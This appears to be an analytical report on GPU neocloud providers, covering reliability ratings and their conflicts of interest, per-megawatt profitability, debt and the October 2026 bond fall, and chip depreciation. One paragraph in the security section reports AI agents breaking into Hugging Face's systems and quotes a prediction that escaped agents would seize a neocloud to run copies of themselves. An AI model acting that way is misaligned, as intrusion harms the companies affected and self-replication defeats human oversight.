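Suppose a job uses 4,096 GPUs at $4 an hour each and saves a checkpoint every hour. On average, each failure loses half an hour of work. If the provider notices within 15 minutes and the job restarts in 10, the failure wastes 55 minutes, or about $15,000 of GPU time. If the provider takes an hour to notice and the job takes 15 minutes to restart, the failure wastes about $29,000. These figures assume a spare server is ready. Without one, all 4,096 GPUs may wait for a repair that takes hours or days.

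In their April 2026 cost study, Nanos and colleagues used this kind of calculation to compare a typical Gold provider, modelled on Nebius, Fluidstack and Crusoe, with a typical Silver provider, modelled on Lambda and eight others. They estimated that a 5,184-GPU cluster devoted mostly to one training job would cost 15% more over three years at the Silver provider, at the same GPU price. GPU rent is about $182 million a year, so the Silver provider would cost at least $27 million more annually. Failures and recovery accounted for losses of about 21% at the Silver provider and 6% at the Gold one.

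Reliability mattered much less when the work was easier to divide. With 2,048 GPUs running research jobs of about 64 GPUs each, failures wasted less than 1% at either type of provider, and the Silver provider's extra cost came mainly from storage. When finished models ran on single servers, the total difference was under 1%, because other servers can take over when one fails. A customer who mainly serves models to users therefore has little reason to pay extra for a Platinum or Gold provider's reliability.

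The study's results depend heavily on its assumptions. SemiAnalysis assumed that the Silver provider had 60% worse reliability in the large training scenario and took an hour to notice each failure, against 15 minutes for the Gold provider. It also assumed that the Gold provider's customer used software that keeps a job running through hardware problems, while the Silver provider's customer restarted from a checkpoint, so part of the gap comes from the customers' software. Crusoe, one of the three companies used as models of a good provider in April, ranked below Lambda by September.

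### How far to trust the ratings

SemiAnalysis acknowledges that it cannot measure reliability at scale over time. A short test can easily miss rare but serious disruptions. In March 2026, Nebius announced in *Urgent Maintenance* (2026) that it would stop customers' machines on every H200 server in a cluster for power repairs. It expected 15 hours of downtime and reported the work complete about 19 hours after it began.

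Providers also had time to prepare. SemiAnalysis sent them its criteria on 6 August 2025 and finished testing on 15 September. Some providers tried to install Slurm for the first time about a week before handing over a cluster. SemiAnalysis penalized long delays and asked customers which features they already had, which reduces the problem but does not remove it. Paywalls make some of its reasoning hard for outsiders to check.

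SemiAnalysis has close ties to the companies it rates. It sells research about them, and 龙 reports in *SemiAnalysis创始人：推理或超越石油成全球最大市场，2040年太空数据中心将主导全球算力* that CoreWeave, Oracle, Microsoft and others have donated more than $50 million of hardware to another SemiAnalysis benchmark. Patel appeared in a Nebius promotional video, GeekWire's *Nebius Spotlight GTC 2025* (2025), eight days before the first ratings came out. CoreWeave promotes its Platinum rating with a conversation between Patel and its technology chief. Patel has also disclosed a personal investment in Fluidstack, which entered the ratings at Gold in November 2025.

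In the first round, Patel and colleagues stated that none of SemiAnalysis's compensation from clients was related to its ratings, but that statement does not cover donated hardware or Patel's own investments. The ratings show no simple pattern of favouritism. Microsoft's cloud fell from Gold to Silver in 2026 despite Microsoft's donations, and Crusoe fell two tiers after publicly supporting SemiAnalysis's benchmarking work. Fluidstack moved to "Unavailable", a category for services SemiAnalysis cannot test. CoreWeave, also a donor, has held the top rating throughout.

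Other tests only partly confirm the ClusterMAX ratings. MLPerf is an industry benchmark that measures how fast systems train and run AI models. In its Training 6.0 round, Nebius had the fastest single-server results on two tests among companies using the same type of Nvidia B300 server. This supports SemiAnalysis's view that Nebius's virtual machines perform well. But companies submit their own results on systems they have tuned, and MLPerf does not test customer support or recovery from failures. Crusoe published MLPerf results a week before it received its Bronze rating. Nvidia also certifies clouds for performance, and Nebius and Crusoe have its "Exemplar Cloud" seal. Nvidia supplies and invests in both companies, so its seal is not independent evidence.

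### Keeping customers apart

Speed tests also do not show whether one customer can reach another's data. In their August 2026 security review, Nanos and colleagues reported that several providers had failed to keep customers' data and systems separate. Many of the problems were simple and involved outdated software or incorrect settings. Before publishing, SemiAnalysis told the providers about the problems and either received confirmation of the fixes or checked them itself. It did not name the providers, so the findings cannot help a customer choose between Nebius, CoreWeave, Lambda and Crusoe.

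The review also described how, in July 2026, OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Two days after the review appeared, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, predicted that the next AI agents to escape human control would try to take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He urged neoclouds to strengthen their security and called on companies with strong cybersecurity models to help them.

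## Whether the business can last: evidence from prices, debt and chip lifetimes

Reliable service helps a neocloud keep customers, and the best-rated providers can charge more for it. But even a well-run provider has to earn back the cost of its chips before they lose most of their value. A calculation for one megawatt of capacity shows how much margin for error a provider has.

### The profit on one megawatt

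According to ServerNews, the contracts Nebius signed in the third quarter of 2026 are worth more than $25 million per megawatt a year, and the company estimates that comparable contracts of one to three years pay back in 19 months. At that rate, 19 months of revenue is about $40 million per megawatt, which is probably what new capacity costs. The large second-quarter contracts, which Webull puts at $20–25 million per megawatt, had a 22-month payback, which implies almost the same cost.

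The example uses these assumptions:

- **Revenue:** $12 million a year, roughly what Nebius's 2026 business earned per megawatt before the new contracts, or $20 million or $25 million.
- **Capital cost:** $40 million, all treated as computing equipment.
- **Running costs:** $6 million a year. 金融界's *股价跳水！Nebius(NBIS.US)全年营收指引不及预期* (2026) gives Nebius's third-quarter profit before interest, tax, depreciation and certain other items as $465.8 million, so running costs took a little over half of revenue. Half of $12 million is $6 million, and the example keeps that figure when the rent is higher.
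- **Interest:** $2 million a year. The company borrows the full $40 million at 10% and repays it evenly, so it owes $20 million on average.

| Yearly revenue | Profit or loss if chips last four years | Profit or loss if chips last six years |
|---|---|---|
| $12 million | –$6.0 million | –$2.7 million |
| $20 million | +$2.0 million | +$5.3 million |
| $25 million | +$7.0 million | +$10.3 million |

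Depreciation is $10 million a year if the chips last four years and $6.7 million if they last six. The company therefore needs $18 million of revenue to break even with a four-year life and $14.7 million with a six-year life. If revenue is between those two figures, the company makes a profit with a six-year life and a loss with a four-year life. Above that range it is profitable with either lifetime, and below it the company loses money with both.

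The running costs are the weakest assumption. At the Ward County rent, space for one megawatt costs about $0.8 million a year, and electricity at an assumed 7 cents per kilowatt-hour adds about $0.6 million. Most of the $6 million in assumed running costs is therefore for staff, software development, repairs, sales and sites that have not opened yet, and a larger company could spread much of that over more capacity. With running costs of $3 million, $12 million of revenue would produce a $3 million loss over four years and a tiny profit over six. The assumed capital cost could also be too high. If Nebius subtracts running costs before it calculates payback, a megawatt costs closer to $30 million, and the losses at $12 million of revenue shrink to $3 million over four years and $0.5 million over six.

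CoreWeave's results are closer to the bottom of this range than the top. It had an average of about 1.6 GW running in the third quarter. On a yearly basis, each megawatt produced $9.2 million in revenue and $0.5 million in operating profit, before $2.1 million in interest. Much of its equipment is older and presumably cost less than $40 million per megawatt. CoreWeave's forecast for the end of 2026, reported in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Revenue Surges 168% as Net Interest Expense Drives $709 Million Loss* (2026), implies yearly revenue of about $11 million per megawatt, still less than half the rate on Nebius's newest contracts.

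Those contracts may end well before the chips wear out. After running costs and interest, three years at $25 million a year would pay for the equipment and leave Nebius $11 million. Three years at $20 million a year would leave it $4 million short. If a $25 million contract lasted only one year, Nebius would still have $23 million to recover from later rentals.

### What rental prices show

Rental prices have changed direction within the life of a single chip. In October 2024, Patel and Nishball reported meaningful falls in on-demand H100 prices over one month. SemiAnalysis still described a cooling market in March 2025. By May 2026, an H100 rented for about $2.65 an hour on a one-year contract, and by September SemiAnalysis found no spare GPUs to rent. CoreWeave's chief executive, Michael Intrator, told investors in August that prices for Nvidia's newest chips were "setting new highs" and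 that older ones were renting at prices last seen years ago, according to Fortune (2026). Intrator has an interest in saying so, but SemiAnalysis's findings are consistent with his claim.

An H100 was profitable at the May price. If each one uses 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling, a megawatt supplies about 670 of them. At SemiAnalysis's 2024 figure of about $35,400 per GPU, they would have cost $24 million. With the same running costs and interest rate as before, each GPU breaks even at about $2.24 an hour over four years or $1.90 over six. A 16% fall from the May price would eliminate the profit on the four-year schedule, even with every GPU rented all year.

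Customers want more GPUs than providers can supply at today's prices, but this shortage doesn't guarantee that they will want as many when the next data centres open. CoreWeave, Nebius and their rivals are adding capacity in response to the same high prices. Part of the shortage also comes from construction delays and slow grid connections, and that part will ease as sites open, regardless of demand.

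Long contracts are better evidence than hourly prices because customers commit money to them. Nebius says its third-quarter customers agreed to longer terms, higher prices and larger prepayments at the same time, which they would be unlikely to do if they expected plenty of cheap GPUs in a year. Those customers could still be wrong. The market went from cooling to sold out in 18 months, so a company that buys chips today should expect at least one more swing before it has fully depreciated them.

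Nebius gains more than CoreWeave from high prices because it rents more capacity on demand and on short contracts. A fall in prices would also hurt it sooner. CoreWeave's long contracts protect it for longer but have kept its revenue per megawatt low. Lambda and Crusoe Cloud also rent GPUs on demand, but at Abilene, Oracle bears the risk of falling GPU prices.

### Debt and the October 2026 bond fall

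Neither CoreWeave nor Nebius earned enough operating profit in the third quarter to cover its interest.

| Third quarter of 2026 | CoreWeave | Nebius |
|---|---|---|
| Operating profit | $207 million | $50.4 million |
| Interest | $846 million | $112.5 million |
| Share of interest covered | 24% | 45% |

Nebius's figure includes $325 million of non-recurring revenue, which makes the business look stronger than it is. If that revenue carried a profit margin above about 16%, the rest of the business made an operating loss.

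CoreWeave's operating profit is growing, but so is its interest bill. CoreWeave's *Record Second Quarter Revenue and Revenue Backlog Highlight Unprecedented Demand* (2026) shows an operating loss of $49 million and interest of $640 million, a combined shortfall of $689 million. The next quarter, the shortfall was still $639 million, even though revenue had grown by more than $1 billion. CoreWeave expects to pay $1.05–1.15 billion in interest in the fourth quarter, about five times its third-quarter operating profit.

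Depreciation is not a cash payment, so a company can pay its interest for some time without an operating profit. Nebius's profit before depreciation was about four times its interest. Excluding non-recurring revenue, and assuming all of it was profit, the ratio falls to 1.25. Lenders often look at profit before depreciation, but it leaves out the main cost of this business, the chips' loss of value.

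Nebius has more long-term debt relative to its revenue than CoreWeave. Its $14.0 billion of debt is about 3.6 times its annualized third-quarter revenue, or 5.3 times excluding non-recurring revenue, while CoreWeave's $46.9 billion is 3.2 times. But Nebius's annual interest is only about 3% of its debt, compared with 7% for CoreWeave, because much of Nebius's debt is convertible into shares.

Investors became much more worried about CoreWeave's debt in October. MarketWatch's *CoreWeave's AI bonds tumble, raising red flags for the wider market* (2026) reports that CoreWeave's 9.75% bonds traded at 81 cents on the dollar on 14 October. CoreWeave had sold $2.75 billion of them only in April. A buyer at that price would earn more than 15% a year, with 12% coming from interest and the rest from repayment at face value. Insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt against default cost about $881,000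 a year, up from $547,000 at the end of June. CoreWeave's shares fell 15.5% on 14 October. EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yield Briefly Tops 16% as Earnings Week Begins* (2026) reports that another CoreWeave bond briefly yielded more than 16% the same week.

No single piece of bad news from CoreWeave explains the fall. Phillips and Peck (2026), in *AI tremors felt in corporate bond market*, found the immediate cause hard to identify but pointed to unexpectedly high inflation, which had pushed up interest rates across the market that morning. But market-wide conditions cannot explain the whole fall. Low-rated American corporate bonds yielded about 8% on average, and Brian Therien, an analyst at Edward Jones, told MarketWatch that CoreWeave's bonds were trading as if they had a lower credit rating than they did.

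A fall in the price of CoreWeave's existing bonds raises the cost of new borrowing, including money to repay old debt, but not the interest it pays on those bonds. David Royal, the investment chief at the financial company Thrivent, said companies cannot refinance at 15%, adding, "That's how problems start." CoreWeave replied that its backlog "more than supports" its debts, and Intrator told staff that markets sometimes misunderstand new kinds of technology company. The backlog is a reasonable defence as long as CoreWeave can deliver the capacity and its customers can pay, but it does not reduce the cost of new loans.

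In the one-megawatt example, raising the interest rate from 10% to 15% adds only $1 million a year, so expensive debt alone would not ruin a contract worth $25 million. The greater danger for a fast-growing company is that lenders refuse to fund its next data centre. CoreWeave has already had to change its plans. *CoreWeave arrests stock slide after posting a strong earnings beat* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that the company expects customers and hardware partners such as Nvidia to supply most of its capital in 2027. Its shares rose more than 5% after the earnings report, having lost over 40% in a month, but one analyst quoted by Dina still called it "a structurally challenged business".

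Nebius faces the same lenders and plans to spend more in 2027 than CoreWeave will this year. It had no comparable bond fall in October, but its shares fell about 10% in premarket trading on the day of its November results. Crusoe and Lambda don't publish quarterly results for investors to react to, but private investors can also lose confidence. Phillips and Peck note that several companies had delayed stock market listings, including Firmus, an Australian data centre operator backed by Nvidia.

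### How long the chips stay useful

CoreWeave has spread the cost of its servers over six years since 2023, when it switched from five. Nebius has used four years, but its goal of breaking even before tax in the fourth quarter of 2027 assumes five. Lambda and Crusoe don't publish regular accounts, so their assumptions are harder to check. In 2025, among the largest technology companies, Amazon cut the assumed life of some servers from six years to five, citing the pace of AI development, while Meta lengthened its own to five and a half.

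The choice of depreciation period has a large effect on reported profit. Depreciating $10 billion of equipment over four years instead of six adds about $208 million to the quarterly charge, as much as CoreWeave's third-quarter operating profit. CoreWeave spent almost $10 billion on equipment in that quarter. For Nebius, moving from four years to five would lower the quarterly charge by $125 million per $10 billion of equipment. Nebius spent $15.4 billion in the first nine months of 2026 and plans to spend far more in 2027, so the longer period could determine whether it reaches its break-even target.

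In November 2025, the investor Michael Burry, who became famous for betting against American mortgages before 2008, argued that large technology companies were overstating their profits by depreciating chips too slowly. He wrote that Nvidia's product cycle was only two to three years and estimated that the companies would understate depreciation by $176 billion between 2026 and 2028. Burry's fund had reported holding options that would gain value if Nvidia's shares fell, so he stood to profit if others agreed with him. He was writing about hyperscalers, but his argument applies more strongly to neoclouds, which have no other large business to absorb the losses. Jim Chanos, an investor known for betting against companies, has raised similar doubts about neoclouds.

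CoreWeave answers that customers still want its old chips. In the same month as Burry's criticism, it told investors that a customer had renewed a contract for more than 10,000 H100s at a price within 5% of the original. Intrator's August 2026 comments about older chips support this. This is good evidence against a chip life of two or three years, because customers kept paying for the previous generation after a new one had arrived.

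It is weaker evidence for a six-year chip life. Nvidia began shipping H100s in late 2022, so even the oldest are only about four years old, and CoreWeave made both statements when demand was strong. A better test would be what customers pay for five-year-old chips when newer ones are easy to get.

Chips can also keep running long after they stop being a good investment. Space and electricity cost about 36 cents per GPU-hour, based on the power needs and rent of the newer GPUs at Ward County. An owner would rather rent out an old GPU for $1 an hour than switch it off, even though that price would never have covered the cost of buying it. Where power is scarce, the owner may replace it anyway, because a newer chip can earn more from the same electricity.

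*GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) argues that a server's rental income must first cover its cost. The depreciation schedule only changes how soon investors see a loss, and perhaps how much more they are willing to lend in the meantime. Nebius's earlier four-year schedule was more cautious than CoreWeave's six-year one, but Nebius gives up part of that advantage by moving to five years.

### Customers who build their own capacity or cannot pay

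Microsoft still needs to rent from neoclouds after two more years of building its own data centres. It was already spending about $200 million a month with them in October 2024, according to Patel and Nishball, and its later contract with Nebius alone is worth about $290 million a month at full delivery. This counts against the sceptics' argument that Microsoft and Meta, which have the money and staff to build data centres themselves, rent only until their own buildings are ready and will leave when their contracts end.

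In a more recent example, EconoTimes reports that Google rents about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs from SpaceX under a deal worth about $30 billion that runs until June 2029. The deal shows that even a company with large data centres and its own AI chips runs short of computing capacity. It also means neoclouds have a new kind of competitor, since SpaceX built data centres for its own AI work and can rent out what it does not need.

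Existing contracts protect neoclouds if a customer changes its mind, but much less if the customer runs out of money. Suppose a customer with a three-year contract at $25 million per megawatt fails after one year, leaving $23 million of the cost to recover. If the provider finds a new customer at $20 million, it recovers the rest in about two years. At $12 million it needs almost six, when the chips will be about seven years old. A major AI developer's failure would put many GPUs back on the market at once, so the lower price is the more realistic one for planning.

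John Atkins, who covers corporate bonds at the research firm PitchBook, told Phillips and Peck that investors were taking "a dim view of speculative borrowing" that companies will need to refinance at very high rates. If the same investors also become cautious about AI developers, which need outside money to pay for computing, neoclouds and some of their customers could run short of funds at the same time.

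CoreWeave depends partly on OpenAI, so a customer's failure threatens it more than it threatens Nebius. The bigger risk for Nebius is that Microsoft and Meta build their own computing capacity. Oracle's lease protects Crusoe at Abilene only as long as Oracle can afford it. Lambda's many small customers could leave quickly, but losing any one of them would do little damage.

### Nvidia as supplier, investor and customer

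Nvidia sells chips to all four companies, has invested in all four and rents computing capacity from some of them. Critics call this circular because Nvidia invests in a neocloud, the neocloud spends the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia reports a sale that it helped fund. If Nvidia then rents the chips back, it also supplies part of the demand for the neocloud's computing capacity.

Nvidia's investments and orders are too small to explain most of the market. Its $2 billion investment in Nebius equals about 7% of what Nebius expects to spend in 2026. In September 2025, Nvidia agreed to buy CoreWeave's unsold capacity until April 2032, under an initial order worth $6.3 billion, which is less than 5% of CoreWeave's current backlog. Microsoft, Meta and other customers are paying for most of the rest with money that did not come from Nvidia.

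Nvidia also has a sound commercial reason to support neoclouds. Amazon, Google and Microsoft are developing their own AI chips, so Nvidia benefits from having other large buyers. Suppliers in many industries lend to or invest in their customers, and this does little harm when those customers have real buyers of their own.

If demand for GPUs fell, Nvidia would at the same time sell fewer chips, lose value on its stakes in neoclouds, and have to pay for more of CoreWeave's unsold capacity. It could then cut back its support when neoclouds most needed it. Small early investments can also persuade banks and other investors to put in much more, so Nvidia may have more influence than its share of the money suggests.

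Lambda is probably the most exposed to Nvidia, because of their chip leaseback and because Lambda is much smaller than CoreWeave or Nebius. CoreWeave's reliance on Nvidia may grow in 2027, when it expects hardware partners to provide part of its capital. Crusoe depends on Nvidia less at Abilene, where Oracle buys the chips. Nebius has raised most of its money elsewhere but still needs Nvidia to deliver tens of billions of dollars' worth of chips on time.
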